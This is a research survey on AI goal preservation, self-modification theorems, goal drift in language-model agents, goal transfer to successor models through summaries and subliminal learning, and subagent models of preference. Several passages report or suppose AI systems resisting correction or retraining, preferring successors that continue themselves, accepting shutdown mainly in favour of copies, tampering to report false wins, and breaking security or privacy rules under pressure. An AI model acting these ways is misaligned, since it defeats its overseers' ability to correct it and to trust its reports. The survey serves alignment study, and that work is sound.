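In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain drives, meaning tendencies that are present unless counteracted. In a conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained why such systems would try to preserve their goals. Suppose an arsonist offers to turn an agent that loves books into one that wants to burn them. The agent predicts that it would burn books after the change and judges that outcome by its current goal, so it refuses, even though its later self would be pleased with the result.

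*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) extends the argument to smaller changes. A chess robot would resist even adding checkers to its goals, because it would then play less chess. But the same reasoning sometimes favours a change. A robot that can't pay for its electricity can't play chess, so if a marketer offers to pay on condition that the robot also wants to promote the marketer's products, accepting leads to more chess than refusing. An agent might also give itself a visible desire for revenge to deter others from harming it. Omohundro adds two odder exceptions: an agent whose goal refers to its own stored utility function, and one that saves memory by deleting parts of its utility function that it never expects to use.

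In each of these cases the change serves the agent's present goals. Such cases don't refute the argument, which is only that an agent won't willingly accept a change that would be a loss by its present goals. The argument also applies only to agents that can foresee their own later behaviour, which rules out *E. coli*, and that have stable goals to judge by. Omohundro expects capable systems to acquire a single utility function, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Wentworth's financial markets are a counterexample, because nobody can exploit them even though they have no single utility function.

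### Three ways of judging a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, stated the argument mathematically and looked for cases where it fails. At every step, their agents choose both an action in the world and the policy or utility function they will use at the next step. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. The interface has a bug, and the agent discovers a command that would set its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board.

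Suppose the agent currently earns 0.6 points per step on average, and would earn 0.1 if it stopped caring about chess. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady 1 point per step is worth 10, so carrying on as before is worth 6. The value of using the command depends on how the agent calculates it:

| Type of agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of carrying on | Value of using the command |
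|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The changed one | 6 | 1 |

A hedonistic agent uses the command because its future utility function will assign the maximum value to every situation. An ignorant agent ignores how the command would affect its later moves, so it has no reason to use or avoid it and may damage itself by accident. Only a realistic agent refuses for Omohundro's reason. It foresees that its later self would play badly, and it counts this as a loss because it still cares about winning.

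Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will keep acting optimally by its original utility function, whatever changes it makes to itself. It may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent would not choose to modify its utility function or its discounting. But he assumed that the agent changes itself only when the change is a definite improvement, and that assumption would also stop an ignorant agent from making these modifications.

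The theorem doesn't show which type a real system is. To find out, a modeller could make sure the system knows about such a command and then watch what it does. If it refuses, it may just have a habit of leaving its settings alone, so the modeller should also offer a change that would make it better at chess. A realistic agent would accept that change.

An agent that keeps its goal can still behave badly. The theorem allows a realistic agent to tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins, because this changes what the agent observes without changing its utility function. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the utility function to change as the agent learned more about what people value, the agent will want to stop that learning.

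### When preferences reverse with time

These proofs assume that the agent discounts the future exponentially, multiplying value by the same factor for every step of delay. Suppose an agent instead divides the value of a reward by 1 plus the delay in days, a form of hyperbolic discounting. It can choose between 100 points on day 10 and 150 points on day 12.

| When the agent judges | 100 points on day 10 | 150 points on day 12 |
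|---|---|---|
| Today (day 0) | 100/11 = 9.1 | 150/13 = 11.5 |
| Day 7 | 100/4 = 25 | 150/6 = 25 |
| Day 10 | 100/1 = 100 | 150/3 = 50 |

Today the agent prefers to wait for the 150. After day 7 it prefers the 100, although it has learned nothing new and still uses the same formula. If it doesn't foresee this reversal, it will plan to wait and then take the 100. If it does foresee it, it has a reason to restrict its later choices. Today it would give up as much as 2.4 points, the difference between 11.5 and 9.1, to make the 100 unavailable on day 10. On day 10 it would give up as much as 50 to undo that restriction, so one that is easy to undo won't work.

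With exponential discounting at 0.9 a day, the rewards are worth 34.9 and 42.4 today, and 100 and 121.5 on day 10. Waiting is better by the same ratio, 1.215, on both dates, because the discount on the later reward relative to the earlier one depends only on the two days between them. A less patient agent, with a factor of 0.8, would prefer the 100 on both dates. To avoid every such reversal, a rule must reduce value by the same fraction for each extra day of delay, however far off the reward is. Among rules that depend only on the delay, only exponential discounting does this. An exponential discounter can therefore leave the choice to its later self, which will carry out the present plan unless it learns something new.

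The hyperbolic agent is a problem for the goal-preservation argument because "keeping its goals" can mean keeping the same formula or keeping the same preferences over outcomes. If the agent passes its formula on unchanged, its later self will take the 100. If it wants a later self that waits for the 150, it has to replace the formula, for example with one that always measures delays from today's date. The same ambiguity can arise with any goal that contains a word like "now" or "me". If an agent that values only its own survival builds a successor with the same goal, the successor will value its own survival rather than the original agent's.

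If a system gives something up to restrict its later options, that is some evidence that it expects its preferences to reverse. However, it may instead be committing itself in order to deter someone else, much as a desire for revenge commits a person to retaliate. Offering it the same two rewards at different delays, to see whether its choice changes, can help to distinguish these explanations.

### How small mistakes can add up

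Exponential discounting prevents these reversals, but it also leads an agent to care little about what its distant future self does. This is harmless if the agent always chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied what happens when an agent sometimes chooses imperfectly, in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*.

They consider an agent whose choice at the start may fall short of the best one by up to $\varepsilon$ in discounted utility. Seen from the start, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. Such an agent may therefore change itself in a way that costs its later self, at step $t$, as much as

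$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The second term is the most utility an agent can get from a given point on, if each step gives between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$ it equals 10. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, the possible loss grows from 0.1 at the first step to 10 at step 45, when the later self may be achieving nothing. The agent has still made no mistake larger than 0.1 by its own reckoning, because losing 10 units of utility 44 steps from now has a present value of less than 0.1.

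Other flaws don't get worse in this way. The table compares the upper limits on the loss, again with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Flaw in the agent | Step 1 | Step 21 | Step 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices up to 0.1 below the best | 0.1 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Utility function wrong by up to 0.01 per step | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probabilities wrong by up to 0.01 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong utility function has no reason to accept a change that looks worse to it, so its errors stay the same size. For the same reason, an agent that discounts the future exponentially but too steeply doesn't become more impatient.

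Impatience speeds up the decay in an agent that chooses imperfectly. If a mistake can lose the agent up to 1% of the maximum, complete loss is possible by step 45 with a discount factor of 0.9, but only by step 460 with a factor of 0.99.

These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, and that no human corrects it. They also assume a strict limit on the size of each mistake, whereas a real agent might make many small mistakes and a few large ones. They suspect that more realistic models would give similar results over long periods, but they haven't shown this. Still, their result means we can't assume that an almost perfectly rational agent will almost perfectly preserve its goals.

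### Why proof is not enough

An agent might try to avoid such mistakes by refusing to change itself or build a successor until it has proved that the result will serve its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in a 2013 paper. They called an agent "tiling" if it would approve a successor much like itself, which could then approve another, like tiles repeating across a floor.

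Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove from a set of axioms $T$ that the action achieves its goal. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule.

1. The agent can't work out every action of its successor in advance. If it could, it would gain little from building a successor that thinks better than it does.
2. It does know that the successor will take an action only after proving that the action achieves the goal.
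3. To approve the successor, it therefore has to show that the successor's proofs can be trusted. For any statement $\varphi$ of the form "this action achieves the goal", it needs to prove "if the successor's axioms prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true".
4. If the successor also uses $T$, the agent has to prove this about its own axioms. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only for statements that it can already prove directly:

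$$\text{if}\quad T\vdash \mathrm{Prov}_T(\varphi)\rightarrow\varphi,\quad\text{then}\quad T\vdash\varphi.$$

Here $\vdash$ means "proves", and $\mathrm{Prov}_T(\varphi)$ is the statement that $T$ proves $\varphi$. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$". Adding "not $\varphi$" to the axioms gives a larger set that proves $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$, which amounts to proving that the larger set is consistent. By Gödel's result, the larger set must be inconsistent, so $T$ alone proves $\varphi$.

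If an agent could prove that all its own proofs were sound, it could prove every statement, including "0 = 1". It can therefore vouch only for statements it has already proved, so it would have to check each of its successor's actions before building the successor. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

The simplest way round it is to give the successor weaker axioms. Let $T_1$ consist of $T_0$ plus the assumption that everything $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same assumption about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, which can approve one that uses $T_1$. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and the agent that uses $T_0$ can't approve another successor in this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found constructions that avoid the obstacle in favourable settings, and began work on agents that reason with probabilities,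 but they thought the underlying problems were only partly addressed.

### Trust without certainty

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this. It defines an agent as trusting its later self, or another agent, if, given the chance, it would not prefer to make any of a given list of modifications to that agent. This definition covers people who trust an AI system, and an AI system that is content to let people change it.

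Their agents follow updateless decision theory, introduced by Wei Dai in 2009, which means that they act as they would have wanted to commit to acting before they learned about their present situation. The standard example involves a fair coin and a being that can predict choices perfectly. If the coin lands heads, the being asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the being pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, the expected value of being an agent that pays is ½ · 100 − ½ · 10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss, so an ordinary agent refuses. Its preference reverses like the hyperbolic discounter's, but because of new information rather than the passage of time. An ordinary agent would therefore want to modify itself before the toss, while an updateless agent has no need to modify itself because it would pay anyway.

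In one version of the theory, an agent chooses all of its responses at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its success depends only on its outward behaviour. A robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron could do just as well by pretending to solder and then acting as the rewired robot would. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has chosen all its responses in advance never has to trust a later decision.

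In another version, the agent chooses each response separately, which is more realistic but can cause coordination problems. Suppose an agent chooses a button twice with no memory of its first choice, and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it expects to get more by pressing red. An agent with such doubts might want to modify itself so that it always presses green.

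Demski and colleagues prove that an agent has no reason to modify itself if it expects its choices to fit together. The agent doesn't know which action it will take later, but it knows it will pick the one with the highest expected utility, so forcing a particular action on its later self can do no better. The proof covers only modifications that change a single response, and it assumes the agent knows how good its later choice will be without knowing what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe their results as sketches and the assumption as rather strong.

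Later work may relax this assumption. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a short follow-up that should be treated with caution, calculates that an error in this estimate carries over to the conclusion without growing. The agent might then see a small advantage in modifying itself, which would disappear only if its estimates kept improving as it learned. Demski and colleagues hope to use logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that one hasn't had time to work out. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result for agents of that kind, but there is still no general one.

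### How much of this applies to real agents

The Löbian obstacle affects only agents that refuse to act without proof, which excludes animals, firms and the AI systems that currently rewrite themselves. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues discuss coding agents that edit their own code. The usual method is to build on the versions that score best on programming benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues found that a version's score doesn't match its potential for further self-improvement. These benchmarks also aren't designed to check whether a new version has kept the old one's goals.

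The results about updateless and realistic agents also describe ideals, since they require perfect choices and, in the updateless case, unusual self-knowledge. Omohundro's informal argument requires much less. A parent who would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children is reasoning as he describes, without calculating an optimal policy. His argument is a reason to expect some resistance from any agent that understands what a change would do to it, but it can't be used to predict how strong the resistance will be. Experiments on AI models and their successors can provide more direct evidence. The calculation about preference reversals holds for any system whose choices follow the formula, whether or not the system is ideally rational.

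Much of the change in real agents isn't self-modification in the sense these theorems use. Everitt and colleagues count a program that learns from experience as following a single policy throughout, because its learning rule determines how it will respond to each possible history. The theorems can't be used to predict whether someone will lose interest in chess after years of defeats, because that person doesn't choose the change in goals. They also don't cover changes imposed from outside, as when a company retrains a language model.

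Whether an action counts as self-modification also depends on where the boundary is drawn. When a language-model agent edits its stored notes, it modifies itself if the notes are inside the boundary, and otherwise it only changes its environment. Tětek and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their agents a separate set of actions for self-modification. They acknowledge that self-modification may be impossible to define for an agent that is part of its environment, as in *Embedded Agency*.

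## Checking what passes from AI systems to their successors

The theorems about self-modification cover agents that choose their own changes. Most successors of current AI systems arise instead because a task goes on for hours, a program starts a new session or a developer trains a new model. Successors come in four main kinds, and a goal could pass to each by a different route.

| Successor | What could carry a goal to it | What else could produce the same goal | Control experiment |
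|---|---|---|---|
| The same model later in a long task | The text so far, including the instructions | Values that training put into the weights | Change the earlier text and keep the instructions |
| A new instance of the same model | Notes, a summary or a stored history | The same weights and prompt | Start another instance without the notes |
| A model trained on another model's output | The output | A common starting model or common training data | Train a second student on output from a teacher without the goal |
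| A model that another model helped to build | Training data, grades, code and design choices | The same developer and common training data | Have a builder with a different goal do the same work |

The controls are necessary because two systems can behave similarly without anything having passed between them. A new shop assistant may be polite because a polite colleague trained them, or because both read the same handbook. Suppose a model refuses to lie in 95 of 100 tests, and so does its successor. A researcher then gives a copy of the first model a habit of lying, has it produce a second successor in the same way, and finds that this one refuses in 93 tests. At most 2 of the 95 refusals then come from the first model's honesty, and the rest come from whatever the two successors have in common. A difference of 2 could also be chance.

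### The same model later in a long task

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then gave the model emails and news articles in favour of the other goal, but no order to switch to it. They scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline run without this pressure. If a model puts 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its goal in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.2.

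When the instructions only stated the goal, average scores over 20 runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to pursue profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" reduced drift in every case. In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit temporarily as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 steps of seeking profit, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16.

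Arike and colleagues then changed the earlier text to find out what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single token repeated to the same length, drift was much lower for nearly all the models, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the model's replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests the models were continuing their own earlier pattern of behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

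Newer models drift less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the profit goal and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure.

However, the result can depend on which goal the instructions set. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing rule and 12 programming tasks in a row, with comments in the code that argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini increasingly broke a rule that put speed ahead of security checks, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it mostly kept to the rule. The researchers also ran tasks without the comments to see how much they contributed. With a rule that put useful data ahead of privacy, for example, GPT-5 mini committed no violations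 without the comments and almost constant violations with them. Grok Code Fast 1 moved the other way, from privacy towards useful data.

Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents tend to drift towards values they learned in training. If so, whether GPT-5 mini's goal changed depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. If the agent includes its prompt, it gave up one of its goals, but if it consists only of the weights, it may have favoured security throughout. A simpler explanation is that some comments were presented as legal warnings, and the model may have broken the rule because it inferred from them that its users would now want it to.

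### A new instance with notes or a history

When a conversation becomes too long for a model to process, the software often replaces the earlier part with a summary. To test how this affects instructions, Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, placed 20 unusual project rules, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, in an 88-turn conversation. On average over five runs, 91% of the rules remained after one round of summarising, 62% after two and 46% after three. The model continued confidently and broke the rules it had lost.

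A model without the summary would rarely have followed such unusual rules by default, so the surviving rules probably came through the summary. The exact percentages need independent checking because Zahn and Chana were promoting their own storage method as a replacement for summaries. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls the same problem "summarization drift", in which repeated compression leaves only a generic version of what happened.

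Passing on the full history avoids this loss, but it can also pass on bad behavior. Menon and colleagues had newer models take over the fund after GPT-4o mini had run it for 30 steps and drifted from the goal of profit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted by themselves, continued the drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the stated goal. The instructions were the same with and without the inherited history, so the history probably caused the difference. But the new models all continued a single recorded run, and most recovered in a similar test that involved deciding the order of patients in an emergency room.

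A model's history can even outweigh its current instructions. When Menon and colleagues reversed the instructions after 15 steps but left the model's own history in place, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched to the new one.

Whether a new instance is the same agent as the last one is a separate question. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, propose five measures:

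- identifiability, whether repeated instances give the expected name and role
- continuity, whether an agent can use information from earlier in a session
- consistency, whether it gives equivalent answers to reworded questions
- persistence, whether its descriptions of itself and its goals stay similar from one session to the next
- recovery, whether it returns to its original state after a disturbance

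In five small experiments with GPT-4o mini, identifiability was 0 every time, while persistence was 1 in three of them. This is possible because persistence compares an agent's descriptions only with each other, so an agent that gives the same wrong name in every session has a persistence of 1 and an identifiability of 0.

The persistence score also says little about how much an agent has changed. Apart from a tiny term that prevents division by zero, it is

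$$\mathcal P=1-\frac{\bar d}{d_{\max}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average distance between the descriptions from one session and the next, and $d_{\max}$ is the greatest distance between any two descriptions. If three descriptions lie at 0, 1 and 2 on some scale, each step covers half the greatest distance, so the score is about 0.5. Descriptions at 0, 100 and 200 get the same score.

In one experiment, persistence was perfect both with stored memory and in a control without it, so memory can't explain the persistence. The instances probably described themselves alike because they had the same weights and similar prompts.

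Asking models what passes to their successors doesn't settle the question, because a little training changes their answers. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five models that an identical copy was running elsewhere and asked whether the copy was them. Fewer than 1% of answers were yes. After training on 1,200 short dialogues in which "I" referred to the model's weights, 70% were yes, and when "I" referred to a single running process instead, none were yes. The training also affected which replacements the models would accept. Those trained to identify with their weights approved of being shut down in favour of an identical copy 74% of the time, but in favour of an unrelated model only 18% of the time.

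### A model trained on another model's output

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a teacher model's preferences from data that doesn't mention them, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual procedure:

1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues thousands of lists of random-looking numbers.
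2. Software discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. The student trains on the remaining lists without seeing the prompt about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student what its favourite animal is.

In one version of this experiment, from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), students trained on 25,800 such lists named the cat up to 87% of the time.

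Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same model. A toy network with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, shows why this might matter. Suppose its output on number lists is $w_1+w_2$, its liking for cats is $w_2$, and both weights start at 0. Raising the teacher's $w_2$ to 1 makes it like cats, but also raises its output on numbers to 1. A student that starts from the same network and learns to match that output will change both weights equally, to ½ each. It ends up with half the teacher's liking for cats, although its training involved only numbers. If the student is instead a different network, whose output on numbers is $w_1-w_2$, learning to output 1 moves it to $w_1=½$ and $w_2=-½$, so it ends up disliking cats.

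The same reasoning applies to larger networks if the changes are small and training minimises squared error. Let $\Delta_T$ be the change that gave the teacher its preference, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs respond to the weights. A training step moves a student with the same starting weights by a positive multiple of $J^\top J\Delta_T$. Since

$$\Delta_T\cdot J^\top J\Delta_T=\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0,$$

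the step never points away from the teacher's change.

Later experiments show that a common starting model helps a lot but isn't necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared students of animal-loving teachers with control students, which had trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The first four rows of the table are for small Pythia-160M models, and the last is for transfer between Pythia and a different model, OLMo.

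| What teacher and student have in common | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither, and different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

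The controls show that the students did not already like the animal and that training on just any numbers would not have had this effect. Tang and colleagues add that the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long training that also damaged the student's general use of language. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that transfer between different models is weaker because the internal direction representing a preference is partly specific to each model.

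In Pythia, part of the signal is how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random with the teacher's frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order, and still got 40–92% of the effect. In OLMo they got only 5–36%, so the signal there depends more on how the numbers are arranged.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a training method that restricts how the weights can change, because they saw no effect when training could change every weight freely. Feng and colleagues found a similar contrast, 87% with the most restrictive LoRA setting and 3% with unrestricted training, but they also strengthened the effect with other restrictions or more data. Tang and colleagues observed it without LoRA. The evidence now suggests that the effect is not a LoRA artifact, though training choices clearly matter.

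A favourite animal is also very different from a goal. Nief and colleagues trained one student to like wolves while its prompt said it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. It mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under that prompt, 20% under a prompt that called it ChatGPT and 13% with no prompt. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students also acquire preferences related to the teacher's, and these often grow more than the teacher's original preference. Data can therefore pass a tendency from one model to another in an altered form.

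### A model that another model helped to build

Feng and colleagues note that language models now write training data for other models, filter it, label preferences and judge outputs. A model could pass on a goal through any of these jobs. Subliminal learning shows that searching the training data for mentions of the goal is not enough to rule this out.

A better check would give the same work to two versions of the builder that differ in one harmless preference, then compare the resulting models. The experiments with number lists do this for a single step of development.

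The theoretical argument for goal preservation gives some reason to expect that a model would try to pass on its goals, and Arike and colleagues cite evidence that some models have acted to stop training from changing their values. When Hao and Ho gave their trained models control over a successor in written scenarios, the models tended to design it as a continuation of themselves. The models only chose between listed options and did not build anything.

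Answers to such questions may also share a cause in the training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question about whether a model would make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the question, inspired by a passage from the scenario *AI 2027* in which an AI system works on aligning its successor with itself. A model trained on many such stories might choose the disloyal option because the plot is familiar. Researchers can test this by training otherwise identical models with and without the stories.

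## Deciding whether one agent is better described as several

Most of the methods so far look for a single goal or utility function in each system. MacDermott's fourth question is about agents that contain other agents, called subagents. A modeller may suspect subagents if no single utility function fits a system's choices, but should first check for a simpler explanation, such as random error or a dislike of change.

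### When one utility function does not fit

Suppose a deer moves between feeding places that differ in food and in cover from predators. One part of the deer values only food and another values only cover. The deer moves only if neither part would lose and at least one would gain.

| Place | Value to the food part | Value to the cover part |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 3 | 1 |

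The deer moves from Y to Z because both parts gain. It won't move between X and Y, or between X and Z, in either direction, because each move would make one part worse off. If we interpret these refusals as indifference, a single utility function has to give X, Y and Z the same value, but the deer prefers Z to Y.

A small bonus can show that the deer's refusals don't come from indifference. If the deer at Y were indifferent, adding a little food at X would make it leave for X, but it stays until X has at least as much food as Y.

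The deer might instead have one utility function and dislike moving. Suppose Y is worth 0, X is worth 1 and Z is worth 2, and the deer moves only for a gain of more than 1.5. Its behaviour is then exactly the same, so three places aren't enough to rule out a single agent. A fourth place, W, worth 1 to the food part and 3 to the cover part, is enough. The deer now moves from Y to Z and from X to W, and refuses the other ten possible moves. If it needs a gain of more than $c$ to move, the two moves it makes imply

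$$[u(Z)-u(Y)]+[u(W)-u(X)]>2c,$$

while its refusals to go from Y to W and from X to Z imply

$$[u(W)-u(Y)]+[u(Z)-u(X)]\le 2c.$$

The left-hand sides are equal, so no utilities and no degree of reluctance fit all its choices.

### Committees with a veto

An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. In 1962 Robert Aumann developed a utility theory that allows this. It always assigns a higher number to a preferred option, but it can also assign different numbers to two options when the agent has no preference between them. For the deer, Y = 0, X = 1, Z = 2 would be acceptable numbers, and so would Y = 0, Z = 1, X = 2. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, dropped completeness from a standard theory of choice under uncertainty and obtained a set of expected utilities instead of one.

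In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) interprets several utilities as members of a committee, each with a veto. He argues that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. An agent with cyclic preferences, which prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, would pay for a series of trades that returned it to where it started. The smallest committee that can represent the preferences has as many members as their order dimension, which is two for the deer.

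Wentworth uses the same idea for behaviour that depends on history. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. If we treat "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as separate states, the contradiction disappears. The traveller can't switch between these two states, so there is no preference between them, and a committee can represent the result. In his example of financial markets, the traders are the committee, and the hidden state is the distribution of wealth among them.

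This representation fits many kinds of behaviour. Even a stone that never moves can be described as a committee of two members with opposite rankings. Hidden states make the representation more flexible. For example, a system that pays to go round a cycle three times never returns to the same state if each lap counts as a new one. A modeller therefore has to limit the hidden states for the theory to predict anything.

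One reader of *Why Subagents?* objected that people who talk about subagents in the mind usually mean something more substantial than incomplete preferences. In the same discussion, someone conjectured that evolution would tend to produce real subagents, because a committee still avoids cycles after small changes, whereas other designs usually don't. Nobody has proved this. Wentworth also left open whether his argument extends to choices under uncertainty.

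### Whether the parts would merge

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such committees would last. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that the members can often gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes, and that the committee then becomes a single maximiser. They credit the idea to Nate Soares.

Suppose that on half of all days the deer starts at Y and can reach only X, and on the other half it starts at X and can reach only Z. It has four possible plans. The last column gives a single ranking that would fit each plan, if the deer still prefers Z to Y.

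| Plan | Food part's average | Cover part's average | Ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never move | 1.5 | 1 | None |
| Move only from Y to X | 1 | 2 | X and Z equal, both above Y |
| Move only from X to Z | 2.5 | 0.5 | Z above X and Y, which are equal |
| Make both moves | 2 | 1.5 | Z above X above Y |

With both vetoes in place, the deer never moves. If the food part gives up its veto on going from Y to X, and the cover part gives up its veto on going from X to Z, each gains 0.5 on average.

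This simple exchange fails if one situation is much more common than the other. If the deer starts at Y on only a quarter of days, making both moves lowers the cover part's average from 1.5 to 1.25. The parts can solve this by drawing lots once, in advance, so that the cover part gives up its veto with probability ⅓. The food part's average then rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and the cover part's from 1.5 to 1.75. A single ranking fits the deer's choices after the draw, whatever the result.

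The parts of a deer can't sign a contract, but evolution could favour deer whose parts don't use their vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell say that training could similarly make an AI system's preferences complete. They present the argument as intuitive rather than rigorous and list several weaknesses. For example, it assumes that the parts agree about which offers are likely and that bargaining doesn't break down. It also implies that traders could profit by turning a market into a single maximiser, and that somebody could charge a fee for arranging this, but most economists deny that real markets behave like one maximiser.

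The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down, so he had a reason to ask whether such preferences could last. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, he replied that the loss comes from the veto rule, which considers one move at a time. Suppose the deer is at Y and can reach Z only through X. The veto rule keeps it at Y, although both parts prefer Z. Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, compares whole sequences of moves. It excludes a sequence if another available one has a result that is better for some part and worse for none, and lets the agent choose arbitrarily among the rest. The deer then leaves Y and ends up at either X or Z, without having to prefer one to the other.

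Wentworth answered that a real agent often doesn't know which offers will come later. Thornley extended the rule to such cases by comparing each part's average. If the chance of getting from X to Z is only ¼, leaving Y gives the parts averages of 1.5 and 1.75, compared with 2 and 0 for staying, so the deer may leave or stay. Another commenter objected that leaving is never worse by the deer's own preferences, because it leads either to Z, which the deer prefers to Y, or to X, which it doesn't rank below Y. Thornley replied that a deer stuck at X has less food than it would have had at Y, and it cares about food.

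*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proves a more general result for a similar rule, adapted from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015). An agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty and however many choices it faces. Petersen also finds that the agent doesn't gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete if no new options appear. If unexpected options appear, it may partly do so, but some choices remain arbitrary as long as its options include several that it can't compare.

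A critic replied that once such an agent has chosen a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete. The table supports this, since the Caprice Rule excludes only "never move" and each of the other three plans fits a single ranking. Petersen answers that several plans were permissible at the start. His example is a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking we can predict where it will go, but it could equally well have set off the other way.

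Thornley and Petersen have therefore shown that an agent can avoid sure losses without merging its parts, but not that real agents will stay unmerged. Thornley notes that an agent may have no reason to preserve the gaps in its preferences. To tell whether a particular system has merged, a modeller needs to restart it many times and observe which plan it follows. An agent with one fixed ranking should follow the same plan each time unless two plans are tied, and adding a small bonus to one of them should break the tie. An agent with gaps may change its plan from one start to the next, even with the bonus.

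### Subagents as sets of options

The committee model describes what each part wants, while Garrabrant's definition in *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* covers only what each part can do. One agent is a subagent of another if its choices help determine which option the larger agent takes. More exactly, for every situation the smaller agent might face, there must be a situation the larger one might face and a rule that turns each of the smaller agent's options into an option of the larger one, with the same results.

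In his example, Alice leads a team of two that has to choose between cake and pie. She can decide herself or leave the decision to Bob.

| | Bob picks cake | Bob picks pie |
|---|---|---|
| Alice picks cake | Cake | Cake |
| Alice picks pie | Pie | Pie |
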